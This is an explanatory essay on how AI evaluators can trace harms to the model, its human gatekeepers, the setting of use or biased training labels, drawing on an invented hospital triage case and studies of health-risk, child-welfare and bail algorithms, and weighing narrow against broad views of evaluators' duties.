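# What AI evaluators should do when a test exposes harms caused by the surrounding system

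## What it means for a test to expose a fault outside the model

AI evaluation measures how an AI system performs and what effects it has. Developers, customers, researchers and governments run tests mostly to learn whether a model's output is accurate, safe or fair. Sometimes a test shows that a model does its job and people are harmed anyway, because of the place where it is used, the people who act on its output, or the records it learned from. Evaluation is a young field with few settled rules on what evaluators should do when this happens.

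In an invented example, a hospital tests an AI triage assistant that uses a patient's symptoms and history to recommend how soon a clinician should see them. The test team compares the advice with past records and finds it right in 92 of 100 cases, about as often for uninsured patients as for insured ones. The team also logs what happens after each recommendation, which a test of accuracy alone would not cover. When the assistant recommends a same-day appointment, staff follow the recommendation for 88% of insured patients and 61% of uninsured ones.

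The model here is the trained component that turns symptoms into a recommendation. The AI system is the product that staff use, which includes the model, its screen, its link to patient records and any filters on its output. The surrounding system is everything outside the model that affects what happens to the patient, including the clinic, the nurses and the hospital's past decisions.

Usage of the word "system" varies, which causes confusion. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) uses it for an application built on top of a model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) counts procurement, review procedures, staff incentives and even political and economic forces as parts of an "AI system". Two evaluators can therefore both report that they tested "the system" when one tested only the software and the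 other also tested how a hospital used it. Kroll and colleagues use the wide definition because, as safety engineers have long known, interactions between components can cause accidents even when no single component has failed.

### Three places where the fault can lie

The setting of use covers the physical and organisational conditions in which the system works. In the invented hospital, the only clinic that accepts uninsured patients might fill its same-day slots by ten in the morning, so a nurse who agrees with the assistant has no slot to offer. In a real and much graver case, recounted by Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker aircraft was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem differed in the new aircraft in ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

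A gatekeeper is a person who stands between the model's output and its effect, such as a nurse, a caseworker, a judge, or a manager who approves a launch. The triage nurses might assume that an uninsured patient will miss the appointment and give the slot to someone else. Gatekeepers also change their habits as they gain experience with a system. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), when a model's estimates feed into maintenance work, the actual risk arises from how operators interpret an estimate, how false alarms affect their trust, and how workflows shift over time.

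The data-generating institution is the body whose past decisions and records became the model's training or test data. Those records supply the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, which may be a poor measure of what people care about. Suppose the hospital's doctors used to send uninsured patients home with symptoms for which they examined insured patients. The records would then show less need among the uninsured, and a model trained on them would learn to recommend less care for uninsured patients. A US health-risk algorithm went wrong in much the same way when its makers used past costs as a stand-in for illness. Because the test team checked the advice against the same records, it would score the biased advice as correct, and the fault would be hidden in the 92% rather than visible in the 61%.

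These causes can also combine. When slots are scarce, nurses may come to expect uninsured patients to wait, and the decisions they make with that expectation then enter the records used to train the next model.

### Who evaluates, and what they can see

An evaluator is any person or body that tests an AI system. An audit is an evaluation that checks a system, and sometimes the organisation using it, against a standard or a claim. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini divide audits into first-, second- and third-party audits, according to the auditor's tie to the organisation under review. That is, evaluators may be internal, contracted or independent, and governments also employ their own.

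Internal evaluators work for the developer, which builds the model, or for the deployer, which puts the system to use. Each has only part of the relevant information. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers hold the training data, design records and test protocols, while information about real use lies with deployers and often isn't collected at all. The developer of the triage assistant could measure the 92 but would never see the 61. The hospital's team has both figures but cannot look inside the model. Neither team can usually stop a launch on its own authority or publish without its employer's consent.

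Developers publish little detail about their models' social effects. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, on seven subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. On a scale of detail from 0 to 3, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Selection probably explains some of that gap, because the researchers chose outside papers that dealt with one of the seven subjects but included developers' reports regardless. Their ten interviews support the same conclusion, however. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

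Contracted evaluators work for a fee or in return for access, under an agreement that sets what they test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the purpose of such work as checking claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. Access within those limits can be substantial. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. But Kalkar and colleagues find that the most advanced developers still largely control what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what becomes public.

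Labs have been loosening these terms since September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that these agreements fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators to have the same access as senior staff, direct contact with company boards, and freedom to publish, subject only to a limited and temporary right of redaction.

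Such access lets evaluators look beyond the model, but only within the lab. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that for many risks, how a company runs and supervises its model can matter as much as the model's own properties. Its examples are whether a company's monitors cover all deployments and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Both concern the lab's own conduct, and an evaluator working inside the lab still can't see what happens at the triage desk.

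Independent evaluators have no contract with the organisation they examine. The AI Now Institute, a research body critical of the technology industry, includes journalists and academics in this group and cites an outside audit of facial recognition in London. Independent evaluators can publish what they like, either immediately or through coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can fix the problem and publishing after an agreed time. But they have the least access of any evaluators and no say over deployment.

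Government evaluators range from AI safety institutes, which have tested labs' models largely by agreement, to auditors and regulators with legal powers. Of all these evaluators, only regulators can sometimes order a change. But legal authority may not be enough to get the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which depended on an outside developer for data about its own algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for that data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely data.

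### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) distinguishes three layers of evaluation by how far they extend beyond the model. Capability evaluation tests the model and its technical components in isolation. Human interaction evaluation studies what happens when people use the system, and systemic impact evaluation covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment. The paper uses misinformation as an example. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements, but learning whether anyone believes them requires a study of users, and learning whether trust in shared sources declines requires a study of the wider public.

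In the hospital, the 92 is a capability result and the gap between 88% and 61% is a human interaction result. Whether uninsured people in the city are sicker a year later is a question of systemic impact. Weidinger and colleagues argued that capability tests are essential but cannot settle whether a system is safe, because context determines whether a capability leads to harm. They considered model developers best placed to test capability, application developers to test human interaction, and governments and other outsiders to assess systemic impact.

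The layers describe where an evaluator looks, and a fault may appear somewhere other than where it was caused. This scheme puts training data in the capability layer, so an evaluator could find the hospital's skewed records there, even though the skew came from decisions the doctors made outside the model.

The same researchers also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023. Of these, 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*).

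Those figures are now three years old, but the way of thinking has lasted. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) sorts evaluations into very similar model, human and societal levels. Practice appears to have made less progress. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes capability evaluations as almost ubiquitous and AI auditing as still immature. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), capability benchmarks remain the dominant standard, even though models with comparable scores can affect users quite differently. The Singapore AI Safety Institute urges evaluators to look beyond the model, to realistic test environments and the way people actually ask questions. However, its guidance is about the application and has little on what an institution's staff do with the answer.

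These are experts' assessments rather than a new count, but they agree with one another, and new US legislation mostly follows the same pattern. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits for catastrophic risks. Connecticut's pilot scheme, which looks at AI systems in use, is smaller and voluntary. Evaluators do test the outer layers, but seldom routinely, and they are likely to come across a finding like the 61% while testing for something else.

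### What the evaluator has to decide

Once the test team has its two percentages, the evaluator, or the lab that built the model, may have to do more than record them. One option is escalation, which means taking the finding to someone with more authority to act, first inside the organisation and then outside it. Another is withholding deployment, which means deciding not to launch the system, or pausing or withdrawing it, as Amsterdam did after piloting a model for screening welfare applications. The evaluator can also press for upstream change, which means a change in the institution, rule or practice that causes the harm. For instance, the hospital might reserve same-day slots for uninsured patients and leave the model as it is.

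This is difficult partly because the evaluator was usually there to test something else. If the hospital had hired a firm to measure accuracy, the nurses' decisions would fall outside the contract, and the firm might not have permission to publish them or know much about how clinics run. Kalkar and colleagues would confine each finding to a defined boundary and treat findings as "evidence, not verdicts", leaving regulators, courts and buyers to decide what to do about them. But their proposed boundary includes a record of who operates the system and who has the authority to decide, so a contract based on it could cover the nurses' decisions from the start.

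One argument against so much restraint is that each nurse sees only their own patients, so if the hospital does not routinely collect such figures, the evaluator may be the only person who knows about the gap. The AI Now Institute also cites a broader objection from researchers Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who fear that attention to an algorithm's fairness crowds out a prior question: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

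The evaluator also lacks control over the cause. A lab can retrain its model or refuse to supply it, but only the hospital can open clinic slots or change how nurses judge cases, within the limits of its budget and the insurance rules. Withholding the assistant is not clearly the cautious choice either, because patients would go back to the existing process, the human or older procedure that an AI system replaces or assists. If nurses working alone used to give same-day appointments to half of the uninsured patients who needed one, the assistant has helped, and removing it would undo that gain without fixing the cause. If they used to give them to three quarters, the assistant has made matters worse. The hospital cannot tell from its test which of these happened, because the test began on the day the assistant arrived.

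## How to find out where the harm comes from

The hospital could have settled that question by logging the nurses' decisions for a few weeks before it switched the assistant on. Evaluators can usually locate a cause by comparing two situations that differ in only one component. If the harm occurs only when that component is present, the component is probably at least part of the cause. The table sets out five such comparisons, with the hospital as the example.

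| What the evaluator compares | In the hospital | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output with the recorded outcome, for each group | The assistant's advice and past records, for insured and uninsured patients | A fault in the model |
| The model alone with the model in its users' hands | Advice on a complete written case and advice after patients describe their own symptoms | Information lost between the user and the product |
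| The model's recommendation with the final decision | Same-day recommendations and same-day appointments | A cause among the gatekeepers or in the setting |
| The existing process with the new one | Appointments before and after the assistant arrived | Whether the AI system made matters better or worse |
| The label with a better measure | Past records and a fresh review by doctors who cannot see who is insured | A label that past decisions have distorted |

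Before any of this, the evaluator should check how much of the gap could be due to chance. If the hospital's 61% came from about 50 uninsured patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 75%. That whole range is below the 88% for insured patients, so the gap would probably be real, but its size would be very uncertain. With 1,000 uninsured patients, the range would narrow to 58–64%.

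### Testing the model alone and then with its users

In a randomised study led from Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues found that a model can do well alone and still be of no help to the people who use it (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

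Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group at choosing a course of action but worse at identifying conditions, with the control group having 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant one.

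The researchers kept the conversations, so they could see where the information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. So about 26 percentage points of the drop came before the model gave its suggestions, and at least 34 more came afterwards, when participants decided what to write down. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with a message that left out necessary details, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models typically suggested about two conditions. About a third of their suggestions were correct, and participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate.

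The models also made their own mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests with real people are slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues also tried two cheaper substitutes. The first was a set of medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The second was a patient simulated by another language model. Simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants did. Their success at this on a given scenario was unrelated to that of real participants, and their success at choosing a course of action was only weakly related. On this evidence, evaluators need to test with real users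 to find out what happens when people use a model.

The study ran between August and October 2024, using models that are now several generations old. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, so the gap may be a different size today. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. An evaluator can reuse their design with any new model. The design includes reading the conversations, and without that step the study would have shown that a failure occurred but not where.

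### Testing the gatekeepers and the process they had before

For gatekeepers, the evaluator needs to know what people decided before they had the AI system, what would happen if everyone followed it, and what people decide with its help. Studies in two US states measured all three and found opposite results.

The first example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, the county's child-welfare agency has used a tool that scores reports of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. In the version studied, the score reflected how likely the child was to be reported again or enter foster care within two years. A call screener and a supervisor see the score and decide whether to investigate the family. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared those decisions with a hypothetical rule that the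 agency investigate every child with a high score. Under that rule, the agency would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the workers' actual decisions was 9 points.

The researchers also watched the screeners at work and interviewed them. Screeners judged each report using everything they knew about it and made allowances for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

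The county later told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The racial gap became 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 for the workers, so the main finding held. However, the tool had seemed 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, and on the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate, so the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was better.

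The second study, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), examines bail in Kentucky, where judges decide whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail before trial. For years, judges could see whether an algorithm rated a defendant a low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The method for calculating risk stayed the same, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Before the law, white and Black defendants at those risk levels received decisions without money bail at similar rates. Afterward, the rate rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants.

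| Gap to the disadvantage of Black people, in percentage points | Before the change | If everyone followed the model | People deciding with the model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County: families investigated (corrected data) | 7.8 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Kentucky: decisions without money bail | 1.4 | 3.3 | 9.3 |

A test of the model alone would have overstated the gap in Allegheny County and understated it in Kentucky. Cheng and colleagues measured the screeners' success against the gap the tool would have produced alone, but the county never let the tool decide alone. Compared with the screeners' own earlier decisions, shown in the first column, the gap barely moved. Other changes in those years could have affected this before-and-after comparison, so an experiment is better where an agency will allow one. *Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which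 giving workers the score reduced racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children.

Even a clear result about what gatekeepers do may not explain why they do it. Most of the racial difference in the Kentucky figures came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges treating the Black and white defendants in front of them differently. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the law, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often with everyone, so training each judge to treat like cases alike would miss most of the cause. This result comes from a 2024 draft. Albright's 2025 version omits the analysis by race from its main text and concentrates on the general effect, an increase of 30% to 40% in lenient decisions in borderline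 cases.

Incentives may explain part of the judges' behaviour. *Who decides* (McKay, 2025) points out that a judge's mistake becomes visible only when the judge was lenient and the defendant then failed to appear or committed a crime. Nobody can observe that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. In Albright's interpretation, the recommendation moved some of the blame for a bad outcome from the judge to the legislature. If so, part of the cause is how the institution assigns blame, which a test of individual judges would not reveal.

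Results for gatekeepers can also change as staff come and go. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers followed the algorithm's scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool existed. An office that loses its senior staff may get different outcomes from the same model, so an evaluator should repeat the test after heavy turnover.

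In the invented hospital, the evaluator still has to work out whether the nurses or the shortage of slots causes the gap. Arrival times would help, because the evaluator could use them to look at just the patients who arrived while the clinic for uninsured patients still had slots. If the gap disappears among those patients, the shortage is the likely cause, and if it remains, the nurses are.

A direct test is to give nurses written cases that are identical except for the patient's insurance. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending matching job applications under different names. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (The New York Times, 2019), Sendhil Mullainathan recalls that a white-sounding name raised callbacks by 50% in one such study he ran. Amsterdam likewise tested its caseworkers for bias before deciding about its welfare model.

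### Testing the label

All these comparisons depend on a measure of a good outcome, and that measure may itself be faulty. The best-known case is the health-risk algorithm mentioned earlier, which US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained medical records, insurance claims and the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

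The programmes were for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost in the following year. The choice was reasonable on its face, because sicker people generally cost more and insurers record costs carefully. Unequal access to care then entered the predictions in several steps:

1. Black patients got less care for the same illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers suggest that transport, work and childcare kept some away, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors played a part.
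2. Less care meant lower bills. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year.
3. The algorithm learned from those bills that Black patients would cost less in future, which was correct. It did this without using race as an input.
4. Hospitals read a low predicted cost as a low need for care, and gave the extra help to healthier white patients.

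The algorithm looked fair when it was checked against cost, the label it was trained to predict. Black patients with a middling score later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and costs were also close among patients with the highest scores. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared how ill the patients were. At the cutoff for automatic selection into the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. An evaluator following industry practice would have missed this, because the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost.

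The researchers estimated the effect on patients by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure assumes that the hospital already knows how ill everyone is, which a real model has to predict, so the increase doesn't measure the gain from fixing the algorithm, although people often quote it that way. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted cost and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic conditions.

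Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, so the data could also be used to test whether they corrected the algorithm's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected very little of the bias. But the hospital was already using the algorithm when these records were made, so they cannot show whether doctors had chosen more fairly without it.

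The researchers took their findings to the developer. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the developer confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with them on a new label that combined predicted cost with predicted health. Obermeyer and colleagues reported that this reduced bias by 84%, and Chicago Booth gives 86%. Bias here means the additional chronic conditions that Black patients had compared with white patients with the same score. The percentage describes how the new score ranked patients in the developer's data, not how many of the patients who had missed out then got help, which would depend on hospitals adopting the new version and on whom they enrolled.

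The study did not name the product. On 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared in print, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro in a letter to the company's chief executive. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. Their letter also criticised the use of past spending to assess patients, according to MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019). Eight of the largest US health insurers and two major hospitals that use such tools declined to comment to Scientific American for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

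Few evaluators have records as rich as these, but they may not need as many. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, examined the health-cost problem again, using a method that compares possible labels group by group. With the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, the method still identified the label with the least distortion. Evaluators need more than one candidate label to use it, so someone has to ask what the organisation cares about and what else it records.

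### Following a case from beginning to end

Many evaluations check only the final answer, but a patient can be harmed before the system reaches a correct one. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 300 medical cases, most of them real hospital admissions. They replayed each case in stages. At each stage, the system saw only the information available by then and had to recommend tests and treatment and say whether to discharge the patient. A language model rated the potential harm of each decision, and clinicians rated a sample so that the researchers could correct the model's ratings.

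In the cases from a Chinese teaching hospital, the systems often reached an acceptable final diagnosis, but in 55.2% of those successful runs, at least one earlier decision could have caused moderate or severe harm. The rate was 76.2% for cases from a US hospital and 39.6% for a public set of written cases, although the researchers ran fewer and mostly weaker systems on those two. Common failures were leaving out urgent steps and settling on a diagnosis too early. No patient received the advice, so the ratings describe what could have happened if staff had followed it.

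The researchers also went back to the first serious error in a run and tried correcting it. Telling the system only that it was wrong fixed 24.8% of errors, and explaining the problem and the right action fixed 73.6%. But a new, potentially unsafe decision soon followed 30.2% of the explained corrections and 19.7% of the bare rejections. A test that stopped once the gatekeeper had corrected the model would count those cases as successes.

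Evaluators should record each step, when it happened and what information was available at the time. The hospital's log of recommendations and appointments is a short version of such a record. A fuller one would also include what the patient typed, what the nurse saw on the screen, which appointment slots were free and what happened to the patient afterwards.

### Mistakes in assigning the cause

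A common mistake is to patch the model when the institution is at fault. Suppose the hospital finds that its nurses favour insured patients, and asks the developer to make the assistant rate uninsured patients as more urgent. The 61% might rise for a while. But an urgent rating would no longer mean the same thing for every patient, nurses might learn to discount it, and they would still favour insured patients wherever they weren't using the assistant. Changing the health-risk algorithm's label was a sound repair because the developer had chosen the old one, but it only improved the choice of patients for one programme. It did not remove the obstacles that had kept Black patients' spending $1,801 lower.

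Adjusting a model to compensate for an institution's failings can still be worthwhile. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examined a model that predicted risk partly from family history, which was less complete in Black patients' records. A version that ignored race underestimated their risk. When the model took race into account, Black patients went from 66.1% to 74.4% of the higher-risk half. Clinics can't quickly recover family histories that nobody recorded, so the adjustment helps patients in the meantime. It becomes a mistake if the clinic then stops trying to improve its records. When the fault is in a formula or device that a whole profession uses, as with some kidney-function equations and pulse oximeters, patching one model doesn't fix the problem for everyone else who uses that formula or device.

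The opposite mistake is to blame the surrounding system for a fault in the model. The health-risk algorithm's developer responded to the study by saying that its score was "just one of many data elements" used to select patients. Albright quotes this reply and answers it with the Kentucky results. Judges there also had plenty of other information, but the recommendation still changed their decisions. The hospital's enrolment figures are stronger evidence, because they show that its doctors corrected little of the bias. When a developer claims that gatekeepers will correct the model, the evaluator can test that claim.

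Gatekeepers may also be blamed for ignoring a model they are right to distrust. Hundreds of US hospitals installed a model from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. An outside check of 38,455 hospital stays later found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms, according to *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In a study of gatekeepers alone, a doctor who ignored the alerts might have looked careless. But no single doctor could have known how the model performed across the hospital, so evaluators should test the model alone first.

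Whether users' errors count as "context" depends on who the product is for. Participants in the Oxford-led study left out important symptoms. Patients do the same in a doctor's office, but doctors know to ask. A developer that offers a medical assistant to the public has to expect users to leave things out. If the same model were sold only to doctors, the evaluator would need to test it with doctors, and the result might be different.

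A third mistake is to look for a single cause when several work together. Suppose the hospital runs a trial in four clinics. It changes nothing in the first, adds same-day slots in the second, retrains the nurses in the third and does both in the fourth. The share of uninsured patients who get the recommended same-day appointment is 61%, 63%, 62% and 84%, respectively. Each remedy does little alone, because nurses who haven't been retrained give the new slots to insured patients, and retrained nurses in the third clinic have no new slots to give. An evaluator who tried one remedy at a time would wrongly rule out both causes. It would also make little sense to attribute a fixed percentage of the gap to the nurses, because nearly all the improvement requires both changes.

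A model and the people who check its output can both fail on the same case. Chen and colleagues cite a real deployment in which clinicians let 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations into the final clinical documents. Either a better model or better checking could have prevented some of those cases.

### How much confidence each later step needs

Evaluators will rarely have time to finish all of these tests before they have to make a decision. How confident they need to be depends on how much damage a wrong decision would do and how easily someone could undo it. In the Allegheny County example, if the researchers had only told a manager that the tool seemed more accurate than the staff, correcting that later would have been easy. But if the county had let the tool make its decisions on that basis, errors in a data file would have changed how it treated thousands of families.

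Raising a finding inside the organisation requires the least evidence. Evaluators can report a gap once they have checked it for obvious data errors, even if they don't know its cause, as long as they list the explanations that remain open. Waiting for proof of the cause would often be a mistake, because the people who receive the report may have records the evaluators lack.

Pausing deployment briefly requires credible evidence of serious harm, and it too can happen before anyone knows the cause. Withdrawing the system permanently also requires the comparison with the existing process. When evaluators have a legal duty to report, the law sets the threshold, which may be well short of proof, and they cannot replace it with a stricter standard of their own.

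Public statements need more care, particularly when they assign blame. The hospital's team could publish the 88% and 61% once it was sure of the figures, but it should not write that nurses discriminate until it has ruled out the shortage of slots as the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues had the developer repeat their analysis on a much larger group of patients, which is more than most evaluators can do.

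Evaluators usually need the most evidence about what causes a harm when they press an institution to change its rules or spending, because the change may be expensive and will affect people who were never part of the test. They should be able to say which practice produces the harm and give some reason to expect that changing it would help. The best evidence is a small trial of the change itself, such as extra slots and retraining in one clinic before the hospital pays for them in all its clinics.

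## Whether evaluators have a duty to act beyond reporting their results

Even with good evidence of a harm, it can be unclear who has to act on it. On a narrow view of its duty, the hospital's test team should report what it agreed to measure and leave the rest to others. On a broad view, anyone who learns of serious harm must act for the public. On a graded view, the duty grows with how severe the harm is, how certain the finding is, how much the evaluator can help and how likely it is that nobody else will act.

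People on all sides accept that evaluators must report accurately, which includes explaining what a test was for. ISED Canada's government guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state a test's intent and the contexts to which its results apply. So even if evaluators' duty ends at reporting, a team that reports the 92% has to add that the figure describes the assistant's advice and not the care that patients received.

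### The narrow view

AI developers mostly describe outside testing in narrow terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the practices of leading developers, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) both present it as further evidence for a developer's safety claims. Both define the tester's job by what the developer claims, and a developer makes no claim about how a hospital's nurses hand out appointments. However, neither passage bars testers from reporting other harms.

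One argument for this restraint is that evaluators may not know enough to intervene well. The nurses might be holding slots back for sicker patients who arrive without an appointment, and a test team that knew little about clinics could do harm by pressing the hospital to stop them. Another argument is that evaluators may lack the mandate, since the hospital agreed to a test of the assistant and its nurses never agreed to have their decisions examined.

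Contracts can also forbid evaluators from doing more than reporting their results. In excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 from its agreements, the evaluator's own work product counts as OpenAI's confidential information. The evaluator may use it only to perform the agreed services and needs written approval before publishing. One excerpt permits disclosures required by law or court order, but the published excerpts contain no general exception for harm to the public.

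Finally, evaluators who overstep may lose the access they need for their work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access and facing legal threats. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest that developers promise not to sue evaluators over good-faith work, but only if it stays within the agreed scope. They also expect some developers to refuse voluntary assessments if evaluators can take findings to a government. A defender of the narrow view can therefore argue that one public fight may end tests that would have caught worse problems.

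This last argument depends on a prediction, and recent experience is mixed. In March 2026, METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the way Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents, and Anthropic later promised outside evaluators ongoing access. However, Anthropic had invited METR to look for such vulnerabilities. The argument also has little force for government auditors with legal powers or for hospital employees, because neither group needs a developer's goodwill, although the employees may fear for their jobs.

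### The broad view

Critics of narrow audits often cite Pymetrics, a company that made computer games employers used to screen job candidates. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes how Christo Wilson's university team audited the software with the company's cooperation. The team checked, among other things, whether Pymetrics correctly applied a US rule of thumb that no group's pass rate should fall below four fifths of the highest group's, and the software passed.

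The audit left out combined groups, such as Black women. The auditors also wrote that they "do not comment on the rationality and ethics" of choosing employees by such measures. Pymetrics then advertised itself as independently audited and presented the auditors as third parties who had run their own tests. But the company had helped set the audit's scope, and its staff had co-authored the paper.

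On the narrow view, the auditors had done their job, since they measured what they had agreed to measure and disclosed the limits. Their critics thought people would give more weight to the label "audited" than to those limits. Financial auditors call this problem the "expectations gap". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the public tends to believe an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors see their task as more modest.

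ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* goes further, arguing that an audit gives a company a legal defence, an answer to its critics and some relief from outside pressure, yet usually nothing obliges the company to fix what the auditors find. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe a related risk they call "bias laundering", in which engineers turn a political choice about what a system should predict into a technical target, and the choice returns to the public with an auditor's approval. They do not accuse auditors of hiding anything.

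An audit can draw objections even when it leads to repairs. In the *Gender Shades* project, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis systems worked well on lighter-skinned men and poorly on darker-skinned women. Microsoft and IBM accepted the result and promised improvements. Opponents of police surveillance objected that better accuracy would make the technology more useful for policing they considered unjust.

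Some evaluators have turned work down because they take the broad view. ShotSpotter, which sells police departments microphones that listen for gunfire, offered the American Civil Liberties Union a confidential review of its source code but none of its data. The ACLU declined, partly for lack of resources and partly because the code alone could not settle the matter. The MacArthur Justice Center later used police records instead, and reported in 2021 that 86% of police responses to ShotSpotter alerts over 21 months had ended with no reported crime. But according to a report that ShotSpotter commissioned, someone could have fired a gun even where officers filed no report.

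These cases show that a company can turn a narrow audit into publicity, but not how much the publicity helped or whether a refusal by Wilson's team would have kept any employer from using the games. Geiger and colleagues themselves see some good in the episode, because the dispute led the conference that published the audit to require disclosure of financial conflicts.

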